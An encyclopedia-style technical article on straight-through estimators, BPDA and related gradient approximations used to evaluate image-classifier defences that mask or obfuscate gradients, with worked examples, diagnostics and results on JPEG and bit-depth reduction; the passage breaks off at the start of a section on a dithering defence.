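# Straight-through estimators and other gradient approximations for attacking non-differentiable or obfuscated models

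## How defences hide the gradient and how it shows

In adversarial machine learning, a gradient approximation replaces a derivative that an attacker needs but cannot get from the target model, or cannot use. The best-known example is the straight-through estimator, which runs a non-differentiable function normally but treats it as the identity when computing derivatives. Researchers use these approximations mainly to test defences. The standard attack on an image classifier follows the gradient of its error, and many defences have looked strong only because they made that gradient useless. Inputs that fooled the classifier still existed, but the attack could not use the gradient to find them.

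### The attack and its vocabulary

A classifier takes an input $x$, say an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label $y$, given the model's parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to increase it.

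An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that the model gives a wrong output. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and it only means something together with a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm counts only the most-changed pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the worst-case loss within the budget as one common measure of robustness:

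$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is distance in the chosen norm. Evaluators usually cannot compute that inner maximum exactly for networks of realistic size, so they run an attack and use the largest loss it reaches.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, with this update:

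$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network, computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate: positive, negative or zero. The attack moves each pixel by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, and the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ keeps the total change to $x$ within the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations. Evaluators repeat this ten to ten thousand times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ instead.

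Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. The conjecture applies to networks whose gradients are useful for finding such maxima, and a defence can make the gradients uninformative.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could only lower it. Goodfellow (2018) likewise notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that fools the model, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound, and that useless gradients can make the upper bound very loose.

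A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model and the defence, though not of the random values drawn at test time. A black-box attacker can only query the model's outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat an attempt at an adaptive attack as a necessary part of any defence proposal. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because making an adversarial example take ten seconds to generate instead of one does not increase robustness.

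### A rounding function stops PGD

For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Suppose the image is a single pixel with value 0.52 and correct label "dark", and the attacker can change that value by at most 0.05. The classifier outputs "dark" whenever the rounded value is below 0.55, so it labels the original pixel correctly, because 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If the attacker raises the pixel to 0.56, it rounds to 0.6 and the output becomes "light". An adversarial example therefore exists, and anyone can find it by trying a few values.

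PGD cannot move a pixel from 0.52 when the defence applies a rounding function $g$ to the input. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel $x$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded value $g(x)$, times $g'(x)$. A rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so $g'(0.52) = 0$ and the product is zero however steeply the loss changes with the rounded value. PGD updates the pixel using the sign of this derivative, which is also zero, so every update returns 0.52.

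A random start helps only by luck. A starting point drawn uniformly between 0.47 and 0.57 lands above the jump at 0.55 one time in five. If fooling the classifier required 20 such pixels to land above the jump at once, the chance would be about one in $10^{14}$, and real images have thousands of pixels. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) describes the full-scale case, in which bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels. This puts a staircase function into the network, and automatic differentiation cannot supply a gradient through it.

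### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is the term researchers use when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring gradient masking on a scale rather than diagnosing it as present or absent. This fits practice, where gradients are more often poor than absent.

A network can come to mask its gradient during training. For instance, if its developers train it against a weak one-step attack, the gradient near each training image may come to point in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. Athalye and colleagues used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design necessarily masks the gradient, and they identified three kinds.

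Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. Rounding is the simplest cause. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients, as can mathematically differentiable operations when following their derivative does not raise the loss over any useful distance.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The defence may, for example, resize the image by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient differs from run to run. An attacker who computes one gradient gets it for one draw of the random values, but the model will classify the finished image under another draw.

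Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, typically in defences that run a neural network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The unrolled loop is an extremely deep network, and the derivative through it shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

To see how common the effect was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), leaving aside those with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the threat model set in the defence's own paper. The finding shaped later rules, including those of *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defended models. It restricted entries to models that in general have non-zero gradients, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation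 loop. Each restriction excludes one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Masking also occurs in undefended models. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, and standard white-box attacks failed on several of them. These networks were so confident that their softmax outputs became exactly 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. On one image, a ResNet-20, a common type of convolutional network, produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. Softmax should then give the wrong label a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but the computation turned this into zero, leaving exactly 1 for the right label. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones, here $[1, 0] - [1, 0] = [0, 0]$, and backpropagation carries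 that zero through every earlier layer to the pixels. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a non-zero gradient. The attack worked again when Mahmood and colleagues computed the loss from the difference between the logits, which skips softmax.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that suggest an attack is failing because it lacks a usable gradient. Most are identified by comparing two attacks, one of which has every option the other has and so should do at least as well.

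*One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, because it could take the same single step and stop. If it does worse, its later steps are probably leaving it stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single input. The attack should make progress at nearly every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

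*Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.* A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, so this should not happen either. It did with thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. The defence's proposers reported 80% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set under their iterative white-box attack, but their black-box test, which used adversarial examples made on a different model, lowered accuracy to 67%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide a group of inputs on which only the black-box attack works.

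*Random sampling succeeds where gradient attacks fail.* In many dimensions, random noise searches poorly because most of its pixel changes cancel out, whereas a gradient attack picks the harmful direction for every pixel at once. If noise within the budget finds an adversarial example, such examples must fill a noticeable share of the allowed space, and a working gradient attack should have found one easily. In the rounded-pixel example, random guessing succeeds a fifth of the time, while PGD from the original value never does. Athalye and colleagues describe sampling 100,000 random points or more. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred inputs, starting far from the original and moving closer whenever one succeeds.

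*Unbounded attacks succeed less than 100% of the time.* An attacker with no limit on the change can replace the image with one from another class. Even at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. Any accuracy remaining at such budgets is there because the attack failed.

*A larger budget does not help the attack.* Every change allowed at $\epsilon = 4/255$ is also allowed at $8/255$, so robust accuracy under an effective attack cannot rise as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should lower it considerably.

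The results for the ballot classifiers violated both of these budget rules. Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. A ResNet-20 trained on a mix of clean and ambiguous marks had a robust accuracy of 0.168 at 4/255, 0.304 at 8/255, 0.647 at 16/255, and 0.644 at 255/255, where the attacker can change any pixel to any value. When the attack used a loss based on logit differences, the same network's robust accuracy was zero at all four budgets. The robust accuracy of a larger network, VGG-16, rose from 0 at 64/255 to 0.453 at 255/255. Reusing the successful adversarial images from 64/255 would have given zero at 255/255 as well.

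A model that shows these signs may still be robust at small budgets. Mahmood and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on clean bubbles only, and under the ordinary loss it scored 1.000 at every budget up to 255/255, an absurd result that correctly showed the attack was broken. Under the repaired attack, the model still scored 1.000 at 8/255 and 0.995 at 16/255, before falling to zero at 255/255. Measuring its robustness at small budgets required the better attack.

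The reverse inference, from no warning signs to no masking, is weaker still, but papers on new defences keep making it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks its defence against three properties derived from the 2018 guidelines and takes the results as evidence against obfuscation. *MPD-SGR* (2025) makes a similar argument for spiking neural networks, whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses, so researchers have to train and attack them with substitute derivatives. It finds that PGD, which takes many steps, is stronger than the one-step FGSM in every trial, and counts this in favour of the substitutes. But both attacks use the same substitutes, and even with a mediocre gradient, many steps can beat one while both attacks fall well short of the worst case.

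*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, offers a better argument against masking because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred examples had almost none, the opposite of what masking usually produces. However, the study included no query-based black-box attacks, and a failed transfer may only mean that the substitute model was a poor match. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks also tend to fail on randomised defences, so a black-box attack may do worse than a white-box attack that is itself broken. They call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Athalye and colleagues likewise warned that the five behaviours may not cover every case of masking. Separate formal tests check whether an attack that shows no warning sign was also strong enough.

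### Finding the blocked component

The warning signs don't show where in the model the gradient goes wrong. To find out, the evaluator has to take measurements, and the gradient itself is an easy place to start. Mahmood and colleagues recorded the largest absolute entry of the gradient at each of 20 PGD steps. It was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 bubble images for the ResNet-20 trained on clean bubbles, whereas it was never zero at that step for a linear model trained on the same data. They add that random starts don't reliably fix the problem, because a zero can reappear later in the attack.

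A gradient can also be non-zero and wrong, and finite differences are the natural check on that. Choose a direction $v$, move the input a small distance $\eta$ both ways, and compare the slope that results with the one from backpropagation:

$$v^\top \nabla_x L(x,y) \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{L(x+\eta v,\,y) - L(x-\eta v,\,y)}{2\eta}$$

The right-hand side needs only forward passes, so a non-differentiable component cannot block it. The result of the comparison depends on the step size. For the rounded pixel at 0.52, a step of 0.01 in either direction still rounds to 0.5, so both slopes are zero and the check passes. With a step of 0.05, the function rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over a distance of 0.1, which gives a slope of 1, while backpropagation still gives zero. The evaluator therefore has to include steps about as large as those the attack will take.

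*DRIFT* (2025) proposes a randomised defence and applies this check to it. The check uses step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 along ten random directions per image, with the same random values in each pair of evaluations so that the defence's noise cancels. The mismatch is mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median gradient norm is 1.67. The paper concludes that the gradients are informative.

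Two calculations make that conclusion less certain. The model takes ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. A total movement of 0.01 spread over that many values changes each by roughly 0.00003, about a thousandth of an 8/255 budget, so the test would stay on a single step of any coarse rounding function. A gradient of norm 1.67 also has a typical slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction, so an absolute mismatch of 0.01 would be larger than the slope being tested. A relative error would be much easier to interpret.

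For a defence that may be random, the evaluator can compute the gradient several times at one fixed input. This follows straight from the definition of stochastic gradients: a deterministic model returns the same vector each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, and a randomised one does not. With $m$ repeats $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and their mean $\bar g$, a convenient measure of the spread is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}$$

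A value near zero means that a single gradient is about as good as an average of many. At $r = 10$, a single gradient is mostly noise, and averaging $k$ independent draws divides this measure of noise by $k$. If $r$ is close to $m$, the repeats have shown no common direction, and the evaluator needs more of them before drawing conclusions. Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the randomness to one value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault that averaging will not fix.

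Recording the gradient's norm at every iteration shows whether a loop is shrinking or stretching the gradient. Backpropagation through $n$ iterations multiplies $n$ Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of each iteration's outputs with respect to its inputs. Over 100 iterations, the gradient falls to about 0.00003 of its original size if each Jacobian shrinks it by a tenth, and grows nearly 14,000-fold if each stretches it by a tenth. Either case appears as a straight slope on a plot with a logarithmic axis, whereas a shattered component appears as a sudden drop to zero at one place. Because PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, a small norm is harmless unless the numbers underflow to zero or accumulated rounding errors grow larger than the remaining gradient and determine the signs.

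The bluntest test is to replace the gradient through the suspect component with random noise, rerun the attack, and see whether the result changes. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Keep It Real* for a learned image compressor placed in front of a classifier. PGD at 8/255 did no better with the compressor's own gradient than with noise, leaving 79.18% accuracy with the gradient and 78.74% with noise. A black-box attack that ignored the compressor left only 27.16%.

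These measurements work on single components as well as on the whole model, so an evaluator can split the pipeline, test each part and split again. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking the model by parts too, by removing those meant to provide security and attacking what is left. If the model still looks robust, some part that was never meant as a defence is interfering with the attack.

The choice of remedy depends mostly on which component is at fault. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the true component on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a differentiable substitute on the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the case where the substitute is the identity. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many draws of a defence's randomness. Reparameterisation searches over a new variable $z$, with $x = h(z)$ for a differentiable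 function $h$ whose outputs the defence's loop would leave unchanged, so the attack no longer has to differentiate the loop. If a defence combines several kinds of obfuscation, the attack has to combine remedies too.

| Kind of obfuscation | Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered, through a non-differentiable step | Rounding, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression | Zero or missing slope from backpropagation; non-zero slope from finite differences with larger steps | BPDA, with the identity or a closer substitute |
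| Shattered, through numerical instability | Very confident outputs that underflow in softmax | Gradient exactly zero on some inputs; robust accuracy rises with the budget | A loss computed from the logits |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network at test time | Gradients at one fixed input differ from run to run | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | Many iterations of a network, or an optimisation loop | Gradient norm shrinks or grows by a steady factor per iteration | Reparameterisation, or BPDA across the whole loop |

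## The straight-through estimator as an attack

The straight-through estimator (STE) is the simplest way to replace a missing gradient. It treats the component that blocks the gradient as the identity on the backward pass. Researchers used it to train networks for years before anyone used it to attack them, and most of the theory is still about training.

### Origins in training

A neuron that outputs only 0 or 1 has the same problem as a rounding function, because its output is flat on both sides of the threshold. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the usual workaround to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's single-layer network of the 1950s. The perceptron's learning rule adjusts the weights as if the on-off output had a derivative of 1 everywhere, like the identity function. Geoffrey Hinton extended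 the idea to networks with several layers in a 2012 online lecture, and *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named it the straight-through estimator.

To save computation, Bengio and colleagues gave a network 2,000 gates, each of which switched one unit on or off at random with a learned probability, and trained the gates to stay off about 90% of the time. Training the gates required a gradient through the on-off decision, so the researchers compared several estimators. One was unbiased, meaning that its average over the random draws equals the true gradient of the expected loss. The STE is biased, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it gave a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for the unbiased estimator and 1.60% for the best conventional baseline. Multiplying the STE's gradient by the slope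 of the gate's probability curve made the results worse, even though this seems to match the forward pass more closely. The unbiased estimator needed a learning rate for the gates 100 times smaller than for the rest of the network, which suggests that its individual estimates were very noisy. In this small experiment on an easy dataset, a steadier gradient estimate worked better than an unbiased one, despite its slight bias.

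The method then spread through quantisation-aware training, which teaches a network to work with weights or activations limited to a few values, so that it takes less computation to run. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues used the same estimate to change the input instead of the weights.

### Replacing the Jacobian with the identity

Many preprocessing defences have the form $f(g(x))$, where a preprocessor $g$ alters the image and an ordinary differentiable classifier $f$ labels the result. Write $q = g(x)$ for the altered image and $L(q)$ for the classifier's loss on it, with the parameters and the correct label fixed. The chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

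$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \,\nabla_q L(q)\Big|_{q=g(x)}$$

For a rounding function, every entry of the Jacobian $J_g(x)$ is zero except at the jumps, where the derivative does not exist. The other factor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image, is usually fine, because $f$ is an ordinary network. The STE keeps that factor and sets the Jacobian to the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_q L(q)\Big|_{q=g(x)}$$

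The preprocessor still affects the attack, because the attacker evaluates the gradient at $g(x)$, the image that the classifier receives. Evaluating it at $x$ would mean attacking the undefended classifier and hoping that the result still fools it after preprocessing.

Athalye and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that these preprocessors satisfy $g(x) \approx x$. They more or less have to, since a preprocessor that changed images a lot would hurt accuracy on clean ones. But two functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. Fine rounding, for example, stays very near the identity but has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Closeness to the identity does constrain the average slope over a longer move. If $g$ never shifts a value by more than $\delta$, its average slope over a move of length $h$ lies between $1 - 2\delta/h$ and $1 + 2\delta/h$. The identity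 is therefore an accurate description of $g$ for moves much longer than $\delta$, but for moves of about $\delta$ or less, the bound allows almost anything, including no change in the output of $g$.

The identity also requires the output of $g$ to have the same shape as its input, so an attacker needs a different substitute for thermometer encoding.

The attack changes PGD in one place. Each iteration runs as follows:

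1. Compute $q^t = g(x^t)$ with the real preprocessor.
2. Run the classifier on $q^t$, and save $x^t$ if the label is wrong.
3. Backpropagate from the loss as far as $q^t$ and stop there. Call the result $v^t$.
4. Set $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(v^t)\right)$.

The attacker has to keep $x^t$ unrounded between iterations. If the attacker stored $g(x^t)$ instead, rounding would erase every small step, and the attack would never leave its starting point.

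In a library with automatic differentiation, the whole change fits in one line. The attacker replaces the call to $g(x)$ with

$$x + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}\left(g(x) - x\right)$$

where stop_gradient returns its argument unchanged but tells the library to treat it as a constant. On the forward pass the two copies of $x$ cancel, leaving $g(x)$. On the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing, so the derivative is that of the first $x$, which is 1. PyTorch calls the operation "detach", and Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, use the same construction to give a binary unit the derivative of a smooth curve. In floating-point arithmetic the cancellation can be off in the last digit, so it's worth checking any final adversarial example on the original, unmodified defence.

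### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose a defence rounds each of two input values to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and a linear classifier computes the score $2q_1 - q_2 - 0.5$ from the rounded values $q_1$ and $q_2$. A positive score gives the correct label. The input is $(0.40, 0.35)$, the attacker may change each value by at most 0.05, and each attack step moves each value by 0.02.

The score rises with $q_1$ at a rate of 2 and falls with $q_2$ at a rate of 1, so the STE gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. To lower the score, the attacker moves against the gradient's signs, decreasing the first value and increasing the second.

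| Step | Input | Rounded input | Score | True gradient | STE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.35) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.25 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.37) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.25 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.39) | (0.25, 0.50) | −0.50 | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |

The first step has no visible effect because it moves both values towards the jump at 0.375 without taking either across. The second step takes both across, and the label changes after a total movement of 0.04 per value. PGD with the true gradient would have stayed at $(0.40, 0.35)$ for any number of steps.

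A stalled loss usually points to a broken attack, but some stalling, like the flat first step, is normal in a working attack when the rounding function is coarse and there are few pixels. On a full-sized image, some values cross a jump in the rounding function at almost every step, so the plot of the loss looks smoother.

The attacker now starts from $(0.50, 0.25)$ with the same budget. The rounded input, the score and the STE gradient are the same as before, so the attacker again lowers the first value and raises the second, reaching the corner of the allowed region at $(0.45, 0.30)$ after three steps. The score is still 0.25. To reach a jump, the first value would have to fall by 0.125 or the second would have to rise by 0.125, and either change is more than twice the budget. No input within the budget changes the rounding, so the robustness at this point is real.

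The STE gradient was identical at the two starting points, although only one of them had an adversarial example nearby. A healthy-looking STE gradient therefore shows only that the classifier behind the preprocessor is sensitive to its input. An evaluator can check by hand whether an adversarial example is nearby when the input has two values, but generally not when it has 150,000.

### Why a wrong derivative can work

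The standard argument for the identity adds noise before the rounding. Take a rounding function with levels $\Delta$ apart, and let $u$ be uniform noise between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, so that the noise spans exactly one bin. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\mathrm{round}(x + u)\right] = x$$

For the value 0.40 and levels 0.25 apart, the noisy value is uniform between 0.275 and 0.525. With probability 0.6 it exceeds the jump at 0.375 and rounds to 0.50; otherwise it rounds to 0.25. The average is $0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.40$, the original value. Averaged over the noise, rounding is therefore the identity, and its derivative is 1. If everything after the rounding is linear, the expected score equals the score of the unrounded input, and the STE gives the exact gradient of the expected score.

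The equality does not hold for non-linear functions. Suppose the next operation squares the rounded value $q$. Between the levels 0.25 and 0.50, the expected square rises linearly from 0.0625 to 0.25, with a slope of 0.75. At 0.40 the STE returns $2q$, which is 1.0 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.80, which has the right sign but is about 7% too large. A deep network is more curved than a parabola, and the error grows with the distance between levels.

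Shekhovtsov and colleagues work through this argument for networks with many layers of binary units. They add noise before each hard threshold, which makes the expected output a smooth function of the parameters, and then derive the STE by replacing the remaining differences with linear approximations. One of these approximations is reasonable when each unit in the next layer receives input from many units, because flipping one then changes little. Their noise is part of the model, so an attacker who adds noise to smooth a deterministic defence is using a different method, which has its own drawbacks.

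A deterministic rounding defence contains no noise, but the spread of pixel values in a large image can have the same effect. If the values are spread evenly between levels 0.25 apart, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker push a fifth of them, or about 30,000 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, across a rounding threshold in the desired direction. Each of these changes by 0.25 and the rest do not change, so the average change is 0.05, the same as without rounding. The defence therefore gives a linear classifier almost no protection, as long as a value's position between levels is unrelated to its gradient. The attack on two pixels depended on their starting values, but this effect largely averages out over a real image.

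The identity can also beat a derivative that exists and is exactly correct. Take the preprocessor

$$g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x), \qquad g'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(500x)$$

The function $g$ never changes a value by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −4 and 6 about 80 times as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is negative at 44% of inputs. If the attacker tries to raise $g(x)$ by following the exact derivative in tiny steps, $x$ moves to the nearest peak of $g$, less than 0.013 away, and stops. This adds at most about 0.027 to $g(x)$, however large the budget. If the attacker uses the derivative of the identity instead, $x$ increases to the edge of the budget. At a budget of 8/255, this adds 0.031 on average and never less than 0.011, and the gain keeps growing at larger budgets.

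Automatic differentiation would run on this preprocessor without error, and a finite-difference check with very small steps would pass, but the gradient is still shattered. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker can get a more useful gradient by applying a substitute derivative, even when the network is already differentiable, and doing so helps in cases like this.

### What the theory covers

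Bengio and colleagues observe that the STE has the right sign when the gradient passes through a single layer of threshold units, but not necessarily when it passes through more. For one random gate, the true gradient of the expected loss is a positive number times the change in loss when the gate switches from 0 to 1. The STE replaces that change with the slope of the loss at the gate's current output. The two have the same sign if the loss only rises or only falls as the output goes from 0 to 1.

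With several layers, an early unit affects the loss along several paths, and the STE gives those paths the wrong weights. Suppose an early unit feeds two threshold units whose expected outputs rise with slopes of 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the first output by one unit adds 3 to the loss, and raising the second by one unit subtracts 2. The true effect is $0.3 - 1.8 = -1.5$, but the STE sets both slopes to 1 and returns $3 - 2 = +1$, which has the wrong sign. The STE is therefore better suited to a defence with a single rounding layer, such as one that rounds the pixels before an ordinary classifier, than to one that rounds activations throughout the network.

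Yin and colleagues studied when following the STE reduces the loss. They call its output a "coarse gradient" because it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual argument that small downhill steps reduce a loss does not apply. They analysed a two-layer network with on-off units and Gaussian inputs, and compared three substitute derivatives: those of the identity, the ReLU (whose derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones), and a ReLU clipped at 1. With either ReLU derivative and a small enough learning rate, the expected loss falls at every step, and the weights converge to a minimum or a saddle point. With the identity derivative, neither result holds near certain local minima, because the coarse gradient does not shrink to zero there and pushes the weights away. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with the identity or the plain ReLU could leave a good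 minimum and settle in one with a substantially higher loss.

Those proofs assume unlimited training data. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) drops that assumption for a two-layer network whose weights are also binary. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, on the order of $n^2$ samples are enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the optimum, and on the order of $n^4$ are enough without averaging. When the labels contain noise, the weights repeatedly reach the exact optimum and leave it. The guarantees depend on Gaussian inputs. In experiments with other distributions, the method failed until Jeong and colleagues normalised the data.

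A sharper objection concerns the word "estimator". Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PARQ*, point out that the derivative of a rounding function is known: it is zero almost everywhere. Nothing about it needs approximating, and replacing a known 0 with a 1 calls for some account of the resulting bias and instability. They propose to drop the idea of an approximate gradient and describe the procedure as an algorithm with two sets of weights. An unrounded set $u$ accumulates gradients, and a rounded set $w$ determines where to compute them:

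$$u^{t+1} = u^t - \eta_t \nabla f(w^t), \qquad w^{t+1} = Q(u^{t+1})$$

Here $f$ is the training loss, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $Q$ rounds each weight. Jin and colleagues replace $Q$ with a softer function that approaches true rounding during training. They prove that the final weights converge for convex losses. This is more useful than convergence of an average, because an average of rounded weights may not be rounded. In this account, the STE is the limit of their method.

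*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. For a sufficiently wide two-layer network with on-off units and zero initial weights, training with the identity STE is exactly subgradient descent (gradient descent extended to functions with corners) on a convex loss without jumps, which is not the network's own loss. This makes it possible to bound how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, and from that how well it performs on new data. The setting is narrow, though, because the trained network makes the same predictions as a linear classifier.

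These results all concern training weights, and none of the convergence guarantees transfers directly to attacks. The analyses with Gaussian inputs average over many examples, which smooths the jumps in the loss, but an attacker works on one image. The attacker also faces a deep classifier instead of a two-layer one, and can search only within the perturbation budget.

The two-variable description carries over almost word for word. In the attack loop, $x^t$ accumulates gradients computed at the rounded image $g(x^t)$, so a step that leaves the rounded image unchanged can still contribute to a later change. Ying's observation also has a counterpart in the two-pixel example, where the STE attack is exact gradient descent on $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, the score that the classifier would compute without the rounding. A coarse gradient may push the search away from a good point after reaching it, so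 the attacker should test every iterate, not just the last, and keep any that succeeds, as in the second step of the loop.

The objection in *PARQ* matters less for attacks than for training. In training, a biased gradient can produce a worse network without anyone noticing. But an attacker can run each candidate image through the real defence, and any image it misclassifies is an adversarial example, no matter how the attacker found it. The theoretical doubts therefore matter almost entirely when an attack fails, because bias in the STE may have made it miss adversarial examples.

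### Breaking bit-depth reduction and JPEG

The first prominent targets were defences by Chuan Guo and colleagues, who at ICLR 2018 tested five ways of transforming an image before classification. Three were familiar: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Another dropped random pixels and reconstructed them by total variance minimisation, and the last, image quilting, rebuilt the image from small patches of clean images. The best of the five kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack the group tried. Their white-box attacks failed, which they attributed largely to randomness that the attacker could not see.

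Athalye and colleagues used the STE alone against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which are deterministic and non-differentiable. They attacked random cropping and rescaling by averaging gradients over the randomness. They combined this averaging with a substitute derivative against total variation minimization and image quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable.

The identity approximates JPEG better than you might expect for such a complex operation. The encoder rewrites each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. The decoder turns the rounded strengths back into pixels. Apart from the rounding, these operations are essentially linear, and the decoder reverses the encoder. Treating only the rounding as the identity therefore makes the whole codec the identity, provided the encoder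 does not also reduce the colour resolution. The approximation is weakest for the finest patterns, because JPEG uses large steps for them and their strengths are often near zero, in the middle of a wide interval that rounds to zero. Small changes to these strengths disappear, as they did for the input $(0.50, 0.25)$, so the STE attack wastes part of its budget on them.

Athalye and colleagues put the transformations in front of Inception v3, a convolutional network with 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and tested the attack on 1,000 random test images. For each image, the attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Against the strongest defence, it succeeded on every image and reduced accuracy to 0%, at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

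The paper gives two figures for that budget, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value in the text and 0.005 in the summary of results. Guo and colleagues set the ratio of the size of the change to the size of the image at 0.01. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 would be at least 5% of the image, so only 0.005 is consistent with that ratio. The headline result covers only the strongest defence. Athalye and colleagues report that they could bypass every transformation separately, but they give no separate numbers for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, the two that test the STE by itself.

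### An adaptive test of a dithering defence

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this kind of defence. It protects pretrained vision models with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a technique from printing. The dithering algorithm visits the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to the nearest of $K$ levels, and passes the rounding error to unvisited neighbours. An optional Gaussian blur then smooths the resulting speckle.

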